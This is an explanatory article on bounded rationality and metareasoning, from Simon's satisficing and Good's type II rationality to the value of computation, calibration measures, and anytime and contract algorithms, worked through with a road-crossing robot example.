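# Knowing when approximate reasoning is good enough for safe action

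## What makes an approximation good enough

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts when it is unsure what will follow from them. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. The standard theory describes an agent that reasons perfectly without using any time or computing power. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they act on conclusions they have only partly worked out, such as a rough probability or a plan checked in a few cases. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have asked how such an agent can tell when a conclusion is sound enough to act on, and when it should think longer or do something safer.

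### Why exact reasoning is out of reach

Under the standard theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act $a$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes $s$, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the expected utility rule its modern basis in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry explains, they proved that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, its choices fit the rule. For example, the agent must be able to rank any two options, and its rankings must never run in a circle. The theorem describes the pattern of the agent's choices but doesn't provide a method for calculating expected utility.

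Calculating the best action exactly is usually impossible in practice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon listed what an agent would need: a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those values, and a probability for each outcome under each act. He found no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. Chess is easier than most decisions because the players know all the rules and a game can end in only three ways. Even so, Simon estimated that there are about $10^{24}$ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a game.

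Choosing an action takes computation, and the world changes while the agent computes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argue that perfectly rational agents therefore cannot exist outside trivial environments. An agent may still be able to work out, eventually, what would have been the right action when it began to think. They call this calculative rationality and see little practical value in it, because a chess program that has it will pick the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

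Standard probability theory also assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already knows, so it leaves no room for doubt about a sum the agent has not yet done (philosophers call such doubt logical uncertainty). The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem in 1967 with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. If the prize is 10 units, a blind guess among ten digits is worth 1 unit on average, so computing the digit can add at most 9. Someone who would have to spend 20 units to compute it should therefore guess. Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the resources that thinking uses would run into paradox, though he could not prove it.

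### Satisficing and type II rationality

Savage's bettor has to reason about the digit and about whether to keep calculating it. Reasoning about the world and about which act to take belongs to the *object level*, and reasoning about that reasoning, such as whether to continue it, belongs to the *metalevel*. *Metareasoning* is choosing which computations to run and when to stop and act. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) applies the distinction to software that builds prediction models automatically. Fitting one model to the data is object-level work, while deciding which learning method to try next, and when to stop trying new ones and re-examine the best so far, is metalevel work.

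In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard for the metalevel. He called the ordinary maximisation of expected utility "type I" rationality, and defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II agent stops thinking when the time and other resources needed for more thought outweigh the likely improvement to its act, a balance that later writers call the value of computation. It is therefore not at fault for missing a better answer that would have taken too much deliberation to find.

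Simon himself proposed *satisficing*. The agent sets an aspiration level, the standard an option must meet, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. A person selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer at least that high. A chess player might look for a move that leads to clearly won positions, check the opponent's replies, and reject the move if any reply prevents this. The player doesn't need to determine whether the move is the best one. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

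An agent is sure of a satisfactory result if every possible outcome of its chosen option is satisfactory, but it may misjudge some of those outcomes. Simon (1953), in the first draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, remarked that an attacking player, whose calculations are incomplete, may misjudge some positions as won, and that the defender's task is to find the lines the attacker analysed wrongly. An approximation that is right in nearly all cases can therefore fail against an opponent, who will look for the exceptions.

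Satisficing and type II rationality are different ideas that sometimes coincide. The economist George Stigler argued in 1961 that a buyer should search until the cost of further search equals its expected return. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, noted that he had shown the same formal equivalence himself for the sale of a house. But he objected that an agent already facing a situation too complex to handle would also have to estimate the costs and returns of searching. For example, the best price to hold out for today equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell today and the seller sets later prices optimally. To compute it, the seller needs virtually complete information about the offers that may come on every later day. Simon's "more bumbling" seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the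 offers.

Good's definition better explains what it would mean to stop deliberating at the right moment, but Simon's rule is the one an agent can actually run. Russell and Subramanian similarly object that the metalevel computations in Good's version may themselves be extremely demanding. Their remedy, bounded optimality, compares whole programs that a given machine could run, rather than individual deliberations.

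Simon's rule also leaves open how to set the aspiration level, which matters a good deal for safety. In his account, the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. That is sensible for selling a house, but a robot that lowered its safety standard each time it failed to find a safe route would eventually accept a dangerous one. Simon described an alternative in which the agent keeps its standard and considers a wider set of options, and he called organisms that lean this way more persistent. When the harm is grave, persistence seems the right policy, at least as long as some tolerable option exists.

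### The road-crossing example

A small example makes the idea of adequacy precise. A robot stands at the edge of a road. If it crosses and the road is clear, the result is worth 10. If the road is not clear, the result is worth −1,000. Waiting is worth 4 for certain. The robot estimates a 0.4% chance of danger, so

$$EU(\text{cross}) = 0.996 \times 10 + 0.004 \times (-1000) = 5.96$$

and crossing beats waiting. For any probability of danger $p$, crossing is worth $10 - 1010p$. This equals 4 when $p = 6/1010$, or about 0.59%. Below that line the robot should cross and above it the robot should wait.

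Suppose the robot knows that its estimate of 0.4% is off by at most 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is good enough, because crossing is the better act anywhere between 0.3% and 0.5%. On a busier road, the robot estimates 5%, give or take 3 points. That is also good enough, because the whole range from 2% to 8% is far above the line, so the robot should wait. On a third road, the estimate is 0.58%, give or take 0.03 points. The margin of error is a hundred times smaller than on the busy road, but the line falls between 0.55% and 0.61%, so the robot can't tell from this estimate whether to cross, even though it is the most precise of the three.

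Whether an estimate is good enough therefore depends on its error and on the decision it informs. Simon used the law of falling bodies to make much the same point in his Nobel lecture. Physicists are right to ignore air resistance when the simple law is close enough for their purpose, but they must then work in conditions where air resistance hardly matters. The law works for a steel ball but not for a feather, and in either case the person using it needs some idea of how large the omitted effect is.

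An agent may also leave something out of its model of the problem, and more calculation will not reveal the omission. Simon distinguished finding the optimum for a simplified world from finding a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one, and held that neither approach is better in general. He had helped design a rule for planning factory production that assumed all costs were quadratic. This assumption made the optimal rule easy to compute, but the rule was at best satisfactory for the real factory. Similarly, the robot's 5.96 is exact given a collision probability of 0.4% and a collision value of −1,000, but both are estimates. If a collision were worth −2,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.30%, below the estimated 0.4%, and the robot should wait.

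### Best act, possible loss and likely harm

"Is this answer good enough?" can mean at least three things, and the robot shows them coming apart.

It may mean: is this the best act? On the road with the 0.58% estimate, the robot can't say.

The question may instead be how much could be lost by taking the act. For the same robot, if the true figure is 0.61%, crossing is worth about 3.84, which is 0.16 less than waiting. If it is 0.55%, waiting is worth about 0.44 less than crossing. Both expected losses are small because the expected loss from choosing wrongly is 1,010 times the distance of $p$ from the line, and $p$ is close to the line in both cases. A robot that cares only about expected utility can therefore stop thinking without knowing which act is best.

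Whether an approximation is good enough may instead depend on how likely serious harm is. When the chance of a collision is 0.4%, crossing still has the highest expected utility by a fair margin. But over 250 such crossings, if the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one collision is about 63%. An operator who permits at most one collision in 10,000 crossings will forbid the crossing despite its expected utility.

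Utilities are rarely exact, and an operator may trust a limit on collisions far more than any figure for how bad a collision is. If the utilities were exact, a strict decision theorist would be right to object that the −1,000 already accounts for the harm, and that an operator who wants more caution should change the number. The limit will also make the robot turn down some crossings that were worth making.

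Simon's 1953 draft contains three decision rules close to these distinctions. Under the first, an act is acceptable only if every possible outcome is worth at least $k$. Under the second, it is acceptable if its expected value is at least $k$. The third caps the total probability of outcomes worth less than $k$. If $k$ is 4, waiting passes all three rules. Crossing fails the first, passes the second, and passes the third only if the cap is 0.4% or higher. The first rule is very cautious because a robot that followed it would never cross a road where any danger was possible.

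In a trial he acknowledged was casual, Simon also gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were reluctant to choose from the given options and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event. The robot could similarly look for a crossing with a traffic light.

### Calibration and discrimination

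So far the robot has known how far off its estimate might be. Usually an agent has to judge this too. An agent's estimate of the quality of its own answer, plan or progress is called its *self-assessment*, and it can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of success. A calibrated agent is right about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well a confidence score ranks successes above failures.

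The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Computing it involves sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. An ECE of zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

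Take three agents that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, with one bin for each level of confidence:

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 |
| C | 99% on its 70 right answers, 90% on its 30 wrong ones | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong. Agent C is badly overconfident about its mistakes, yet anyone who learned to distrust the answers it gives with 90% confidence could identify every mistake.

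Two calibrated robots can have different numbers of collisions. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 roads are dangerous. A robot that reports a 0.4% chance of danger at every road is calibrated. It crosses all 1,000, averages 5.96 per road and has four collisions. Another robot can recognise 800 of the roads as safe, and reports 2% at the remaining 200, which include the four dangerous ones. It is also calibrated, but it crosses only the 800 and waits at the 200, so it averages 8.8 and has no collisions.

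Good ranking is not enough either, because the robot compares its estimate with a fixed threshold. A robot could rank roads perfectly by risk but report half the true probability each time, and its AUROC would be the same as if it reported the true figures. At a road where the danger is 1%, it would report 0.5% and cross, for an expected utility of −0.1 when it could have had 4. ECE would not give much warning, because an error of half a percentage point adds at most 0.005 to the average, which would count as excellent in most settings. Both measures summarise performance over many answers, while the robot's choice depends on whether its estimates are accurate near the 0.59% threshold. Evidence about their accuracy there accumulates slowly. A robot that faces a true danger of 1% at every crossing still has about a 37% chance of making its first 100 crossings without incident.

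## The value of one more computation

So far the robot has acted on whatever estimate it had. It could first try to improve the estimate, for instance by running a slower analysis of its camera images. Whether to do so is also a decision, which the robot can make by comparing expected utilities, as it does for crossing and waiting. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits this observation to J. E. Matheson, who in 1968 borrowed it from Ronald Howard's theory of what information is worth to a decision-maker. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard formula for the value of a computation and set it out in full in 1991.

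### The formula

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, go through Russell and Wefald's derivation step by step. At any moment the agent has a default act $\alpha$, the one that looks best on its present estimates. It can take $\alpha$ now or run a computation $c$ first. The computation has no effect on the outside world, where time simply passes, so any benefit must come from the act the agent takes afterwards. If $c$ can have several results $r$, and $\alpha_r$ is the act that looks best after result $r$, the net value of the computation is

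$$V(c) = \sum_r P(r)\, EU(\alpha_r \mid r) \;-\; EU(\alpha) \;-\; \text{cost}(c)$$

The ideal agent runs the computation with the highest net value, updates its estimates, and repeats until no computation has positive net value. Then it takes its default act.

Subtracting a single penalty for delay works only if delay lowers the value of every act by the same amount. This is often roughly true, but not for a robot at the kerb with a truck approaching, because a few seconds' delay may ruin its chance to cross without making waiting any worse.

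On the road where the chance of danger is 0.4%, crossing is worth 5.96 and waiting is worth 4. Suppose the slower analysis costs 0.5, raises an alarm on 75% of dangerous roads, and also raises one on 10% of safe roads. The robot should then expect an alarm 10.26% of the time (0.3% true alarms and 9.96% false ones). After an alarm the chance of danger is about 2.9%, which makes crossing worth −19.5, so the robot should wait. With no alarm the chance of danger falls to about 0.11%, and crossing is worth 8.87. The expected utility with the check, before its cost, is

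$$0.8974 \times 8.87 + 0.1026 \times 4 \approx 8.37$$

The check adds 2.41 and costs 0.5. Its net value is 1.91, so the robot should think on.

All of the 2.41 comes from the alarms. When there is no alarm the robot crosses, as it would have done anyway. When there is one, the robot gets 4 by waiting, where crossing would have brought −19.5 on average. The robot's prospects look worse after an alarm than they did before (4 instead of 5.96), but this is the only case in which the check has helped. Rewriting the formula makes the point general:

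$$V(c) = \sum_r P(r)\,\big[EU(\alpha_r \mid r) - EU(\alpha \mid r)\big] \;-\; \text{cost}(c)$$

Any result that leaves the default act in place adds zero to the sum. If no possible result would change the act, the computation is a pure loss, however much the agent would learn from it. The same check has very different values on different roads:

| Chance of danger before the check | Best act now | Best act after no alarm | Best act after an alarm | Gain before cost | Net value |
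|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | cross | cross | cross | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.4% | cross | cross | wait | 2.41 | 1.91 |
| 0.58% | cross | cross | wait | 3.77 | 3.27 |
| 5% | wait | wait | wait | 0 | −0.50 |

On the road with a 5% chance of danger, a check that raised no alarm would cut that chance to 1.4%. This is a large change in belief, but 1.4% is still above the 0.59% threshold, so the robot would wait whatever the check showed. The check is worth running only when the chance of danger before the check is between about 0.15% and 1.9%.

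On the 0.58% road, calculating the probability more exactly is worth at most 0.08, because crossing and waiting have nearly equal value. The check instead provides evidence about whether this particular road is clear, which moves the estimate to either 0.16% or 4.2%. So a robot can have good reason to run the check even when it is right to stop refining the probability.

### Beliefs about one's own future estimates

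The two versions of the formula agree only if the agent's beliefs about its future estimates are coherent, meaning that the later estimate, averaged over the possible results, equals the present one. The road check meets this condition, because $0.1026 \times 2.924\% + 0.8974 \times 0.1114\% = 0.4\%$. A robot that expected the check to raise its estimate on average would already have reason to raise it.

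Without coherence, the formula can assign a positive value to computation that doesn't change the decision. For example, a badly built program might predict that more computation will raise its estimate for crossing from 5.96 to 7 on average. If it compares the new estimate with the old one, it will calculate a gain of 1.04 even if it would cross in every case. Real programs easily violate coherence, partly because the act with the highest estimate in a noisy comparison is, on average, overrated.

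Savage's problem with the digit of π also affects the formula, because a perfectly coherent agent would gain nothing from computation. Klimenko, Kurniawati and Gallagher (2015), in *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search*, note that the utility estimates in DTA*, one of Russell and Wefald's search programs, cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility.

Their remedy is to treat search as ordinary learning about the world. A search program uses only a few features of each position, such as a rough distance to the goal, and many different problems share the same features. So the program can start with probabilities over the problems it might be facing and update them as it uncovers more positions, which makes the formula valid again. But the probabilities depend on a model of how one position's features relate to the next one's, and if that model is wrong, the program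 will misestimate the value of further search.

### Search programs that use the formula

The exact value of a computation is hard to calculate, even for a coherent agent, because it depends on which computations the agent will run afterwards. Schut and Wooldridge describe two of Russell and Wefald's simplifications. In the first, the agent compares single steps of computation instead of whole sequences. In the second, the single-step assumption, the agent values each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald also treated computations as independent, meaning that each one changes the estimate for only one act.

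With these simplifications the arithmetic is manageable. Suppose a game program's best move so far is worth $m$, and a computation would give some other move a new value $x$ with probability density $p(x)$. The expected benefit is

$$\int_m^{\infty} (x - m)\, p(x)\, dx$$

Only values above $m$ count, since the program would otherwise keep its current choice. The density can come from statistics on how much similar computations changed the estimates in the past.

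Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built an Othello program called MGSS* on this basis. They played it against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Both programs used the same function to score positions. MGSS* won decisively and examined significantly fewer positions.

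MGSS* had to generate all the replies to a position at once. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) describes an improved version that could generate them one at a time. Russell set its time penalty so that it would play at least as well as alpha-beta, then compared how many positions each program examined. Against alpha-beta looking two moves ahead, each program won 8 of 16 games, and the new program examined 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. Against a six-move search, it won 6 of 8 games and examined 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, or about one sixtieth as many. Eight games is a tiny sample, and Russell called the results preliminary. The count also leaves out the time the new program spent deciding what to examine, though a factor of sixty leaves a lot of room for that overhead.

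Much of the pruning follows from the rule that a computation has no value if it cannot change the choice. Suppose the best move so far is worth 0.5, and the program has found a reply that limits another move to at most 0.3. The opponent's other replies cannot raise that move's value above 0.3, so the program should ignore them. Alpha-beta search skips branches for the same reason. Russell's program also ranks the remaining branches, so it can skip one that might change the choice but probably won't.

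DTA* applies similar reasoning to problems without an opponent, such as sliding-tile puzzles and robot path planning. As Prasangsit (1999) summarises it in *Application to Problem-Solving Search*, more search can displace the current best move only by raising its estimated cost above that of the runner-up. This requires every promising continuation of the best move to turn out badly. The program therefore starts with the continuation least likely to turn out badly, because if that one doesn't, the program can skip the others.

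### Deliberation as a decision process

Hay and colleagues dropped the simplifications and stated the whole problem exactly, as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of choice over time, made up of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. In their metalevel version, a state is the list of results the agent has computed so far. The available actions are the remaining computations, plus one that stops deliberation. Each computation has a reward of $-c$, its cost. On stopping, the agent takes the act with the highest estimate and receives that estimate as its reward. If $\mu_i$ is the estimated utility of act $i$ when the agent stops, and $N$ is the number of computations it has run, the best policy maximises

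$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i - cN\big]$$

In their main example, each act either succeeds or fails, and its unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate any act as often as it likes. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations of an act, it estimates that act's success rate as $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

Choosing which computation to run next resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. Game programs of the time relied on this similarity. UCT, then the leading method for choosing which lines of play to simulate in Go, uses a bandit rule. Hay and colleagues argue that the comparison is misleading. Every pull affects the gambler's winnings, whereas simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. An agent that follows a bandit rule therefore simulates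 low-rated options less often than it should. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, because they are designed for endless sequences of pulls.

In the standard bandit problem, a gambler can play optimally by giving each machine a score that depends on that machine alone and always playing the highest. This theorem also fails for choosing computations, as Hay and colleagues show with a counterexample involving three acts. Act 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and act 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, both at even odds, and act 3 has a known value. Learning the value of act 1 or act 2 reduces the payoff by 0.2. If act 3 is worth 0, the agent should look at act 1 first, which gives an expected payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with act 2. If act 3 is worth 1, starting with act 2 is better, by 1.20 to 1.14. Changing only the value of act 3 changes which computation is best, so an agent cannot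 score each computation without considering the other acts.

Hay and colleagues also proved that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. On the 0.4% road, knowing for certain whether the road was clear would raise expected utility from 5.96 to 9.98, a gain of 4.02. Each check lowers utility by 0.5, so the best policy runs no more than about eight checks on average.

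The limit applies only to the average. Suppose one act succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. If each simulation takes little compute, the agent should simulate the second act until successes clearly outnumber failures, or the reverse. Whenever the two counts are equal again, the agent faces the same decision as at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is, however many simulations the agent has already run. Long deliberations of this kind are exponentially unlikely, but there is no fixed number of simulations after which the agent should always stop, and it can end up using more computation than the decision was worth.

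### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Russell and Wefald themselves showed in 1989 that the single-step assumption is untenable in general. Suppose one act yields 0.55 for certain. Another yields 1 if two independent checks both pass and nothing otherwise, and each check has an even chance of passing. The risky act is currently worth 0.25. If one check is run and passes, the act is worth 0.5, which is still less than 0.55. No single check can change the choice, so if running a check reduces the payoff by 0.02, its one-step value is −0.02. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore takes the 0.55.

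The better plan is to run one check and run the other only if the first passes. Both pass a quarter of the time, and the agent then gets 1. Otherwise it takes the sure 0.55, so the average is 0.6625 before any deduction for the checks. Each check deducts 0.02, and the agent runs the second one half the time, so the expected deduction is 0.03. The plan is therefore worth 0.6325, which is 0.0825 more than acting at once. Always running both checks would still give a net gain of 0.0725.

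Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, report that this situation is common in game search, where a single simulation is often not worth the time it takes but several together are. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. Its recommendation to stop is reliable only if it would also recommend stopping in every state the agent could reach by computing further. The two-check problem doesn't meet this condition, because once one check has passed, the other has a one-step value of 0.205.

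Stopping early is harmless if the default act is safe, but the default may be the dangerous act. On the road with a 0.05% chance of danger, suppose each check now reduces the payoff by only 0.1. One alarm raises the chance of danger to 0.37%, which is still below the threshold for waiting, so the check has no value under the one-step rule and the robot crosses. If the robot could run the check twice, with independent errors, two alarms would raise the chance to 2.7% and it should wait. Checking once, and again only after an alarm, has a net value of about 0.11 and would stop the robot on 56% of the dangerous roads, whereas a robot that looks only one step ahead stops on none.

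*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the one-step rule loses. The rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, and otherwise it stops too early. The paper gives the example of an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado, where one simulation may be too weak to rule out the need but two might be enough. In one set of tests, an agent could run up to 24 simulations to choose between two to five actions that each either succeed or fail. After a penalty was subtracted for each simulation, the best possible policy scored 0.66 on average and the one-step rule scored 0.60. Acting without any simulations would score 0.5, so the rule captured a little less than two thirds of the available gain. A policy that always used every simulation scored only 0.20, but the penalty was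 as high as 0.1 per simulation, so the comparison doesn't show that overthinking is generally the worse mistake.

Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise called the blinkered policy. It considers sequences of computations of any length, as long as each sequence bears on a single act. It solves the two-check problem, since both checks concern the risky act. In tests on problems with 25 acts, it clearly outperformed every other method they tried, including the one-step rule. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

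The blinkered policy can still stop too early when the agent needs to learn about two acts before it would change its choice. Suppose act A is worth 0.4 or 0.8 and act B is worth 0.1 or 0.55, independently and with equal probability. A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.325, so the agent would still choose A if it learned only that A is worth 0.4, or only that B is worth 0.55. But if both are true, B is better by 0.15. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.01, checking A and then, if A is worth 0.4, checking B has an expected net value of 0.0225, which the blinkered policy misses.

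In Go there were no ready probabilities for how simulations would turn out, so Hay and colleagues used an upper limit on the value of more simulations instead. Scores run from 0 to 1. If the best move averages $m$, and another move averages $d$ less after $n$ simulations, the value of each further simulation of that other move is at most

$$\frac{2(1-m)}{n}\, e^{-1.37\, d^2 n}$$

With $m = 0.6$ and $n = 100$, the limit is about 0.006 for a move that trails by 0.05 and about 0.00003 for one that trails by 0.2. Their program stopped simulating when the limits for all moves fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9×9 board, it won up to 64% of its games against the same program running ordinary UCT. The advantage was greatest at about 10,000 simulations per move. With far fewer, stopping early led to poor moves, and with far more, the saved simulations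 added little.

Those experiments applied the new rule only to the choice of the immediate move and used UCT deeper in the tree, where simulations are meant to improve an estimate, not to pick an act. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends the definition to acts the agent would take later in a plan, and accounts for the computations it might still run before taking them. The extended values are more accurate, but calculating them takes so much computation that the method has few immediate practical uses.

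## Algorithms that can stop at any time, and how to monitor them

The search programs above had to choose among many computations. An agent running a single algorithm that keeps improving its answer only has to decide when to stop. Many algorithms can't be stopped early because they have no usable answer until they finish. An *anytime algorithm* has a usable answer whenever the agent stops it, and its answers tend to improve with time. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, trace the term to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy in 1988, and a similar idea called flexible computation to Eric Horvitz in 1987.

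A common example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A program can start with any round trip and keep rearranging parts of it whenever that makes the trip shorter. If the agent interrupts the program, the program returns the shortest trip found so far.

Anytime algorithms differ in how their answers improve with time. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) lists three measures of quality: how certain the answer is to be correct, how close it is to the exact answer, and how detailed it is. The risk of stopping early depends on which of these is improving. If a doctor interrupts a medical program that adds detail over time, the diagnosis will be vague but correct, whereas a program that gains certainty over time may give a wrong diagnosis.

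### Performance profiles and the cost of time

A *performance profile* describes how an algorithm's answer quality depends on its running time. The simplest kind is an average over past runs. If $P(q \mid t)$ is the share of runs that had quality $q$ after time $t$, the expected quality is

$$Q(t) = \sum_q P(q \mid t)\, q$$

The agent also needs a *time-dependent utility*, $U(q,t)$, which is the value of having an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$. Often this splits into the value of the answer and the cost of the delay:

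$$U(q,t) = u(q) - \text{cost}(t)$$

Suppose the value of an answer equals its quality and each second costs 0.06:

| Seconds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Cost of time | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Net value | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The agent should stop after three seconds. A fourth second would improve the answer by 0.05 on average, which is less than the 0.06 lost by waiting.

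Here the agent could have found the best stopping time by looking only one second ahead. Zilberstein proved that this works if the agent checks often enough, the expected gains from running longer keep shrinking, and each further second of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. If the gains don't keep shrinking, the agent may stop too early, as in the two-check problem.

### Algorithms that need to know their time limit

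Some algorithms give better answers when they have more time, but the amount of time must be set before they start. Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, called these contract algorithms, to distinguish them from interruptible ones. One example is a game program that uses its deadline to set how many moves ahead it will search. If it is stopped before that deadline, it may have no useful result.

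Systems with several parts tend to be contract algorithms even if every part is interruptible. Zilberstein gives the example of a repair system that first diagnoses a fault and then plans a treatment. In a simplified version, diagnosis reaches quality $1 - e^{-\lambda_1 x}$ after $x$ seconds, treatment reaches $1 - e^{-\lambda_2 (t-x)}$ in the remaining $t - x$ seconds, and the quality of the whole is the sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to spend on diagnosis:

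$$x = \frac{\ln \lambda_1 - \ln \lambda_2 + \lambda_2 t}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, a system with one second should spend 0.8 seconds on diagnosis. A system with four seconds should spend 1.8 seconds on it, so if someone interrupts that system after one second, it will not have begun to plan a treatment.

Russell and Zilberstein found a simple way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs the algorithm with a limit of 1 second, then again with limits of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the answer from the last run that finished. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. Just before the fourth run ends, for example, almost 15 seconds have passed, but the agent has only the answer from the 4-second run. Had it known the deadline, it could have given the algorithm all 15 seconds, or 3.75 times as long.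 In general, just before run $i$ finishes, the ratio is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{i-1}}{2^{i-2}} = \frac{2^i - 1}{2^{i-2}} = 4 - \frac{1}{2^{i-2}}$$

which approaches 4 but never reaches it. The interruptible version therefore needs at most about four times as long to guarantee an answer of the same quality.

Doubling the length of each run is best. If each run is $r$ times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches $r^2/(r-1)$, which is 4.5 for both $r = 1.5$ and $r = 3$ and falls to its minimum of 4 at $r = 2$. In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999), Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved that no other sequence of runs on a single processor has a better worst case. Extra processors lower the ratio because they can work on runs of different lengths at the same time. Greenwald and Zilberstein give a best possible ratio of about 2.6 for two processors and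 1.4 for ten.

The usual penalty may be smaller than the worst case. Zilberstein reports that when A. Pos built a fault-diagnosis system in both forms, the interruptible one took only about twice as long. The analysis also assumes that each run starts from scratch, so an algorithm that can reuse its earlier results may lose less. The loss in quality can also be proportionally smaller than the fourfold increase in running time. With the profile in the table, an interruption just before 15 seconds leaves the agent with a four-second answer of quality 0.85. Early interruptions lose more quality. Just before three seconds, the agent has only the one-second answer, with quality 0.50, when a three-second run would have given 0.80.

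The agent can avoid the penalty if it can predict how the value of an answer will change with time. Zilberstein gives the example of chess, where the position stays the same while the player thinks. But in intensive care, stock trading and highway driving, unpredictable events may suddenly require an immediate answer.

### Deciding when to stop and when to look

The three-second limit in the example comes from an average, and the agent could do better by watching how the current run is going. Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein describe a way to do this in *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) and a longer 2001 paper. Their monitor is a second program that observes the algorithm and decides when to stop it. It accounts for how much progress varies between runs, how well it can estimate the quality of the current answer, and how much time each observation takes.

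Suppose every run in the example has quality 0.50 after one second. During each of the next three seconds, a run still at 0.50 has a 50% chance of finding an answer with quality 0.90, after which it stops improving. In the fifth second, the chance is 40%. The average quality then matches the table, but no single run follows that average. After three seconds, three quarters of the runs are at 0.90 and the rest are still at 0.50.

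The monitor needs a table, compiled from past runs, of the chance $P(q' \mid q, t, \Delta t)$ that an answer with quality $q$ at time $t$ will have quality $q'$ after a further $\Delta t$. It then works backwards from the last moment at which the agent can act, a method called dynamic programming. If looking at the current quality costs nothing, the value of being at quality $q$ at time $t$ is the larger of the value of stopping and the expected value of continuing:

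$$V(q,t) = \max\Big\{\, U(q,t),\;\; \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q, t, \Delta t)\, V(q', t + \Delta t) \Big\}$$

In the example, the agent must act by five seconds. An answer of quality 0.90 is then worth 0.60 after the cost of time, and one of quality 0.50 is worth 0.20. At four seconds, an agent with quality 0.50 can stop and get 0.26. If it continues, it can expect $0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.36$, so it should continue. That 0.36 goes into the calculation for three seconds, where continuing is worth $0.5 \times 0.66 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.51$, and so on back to the start:

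| Seconds elapsed | Stop at quality 0.90 | Stop at quality 0.50 | Continue from quality 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | – |

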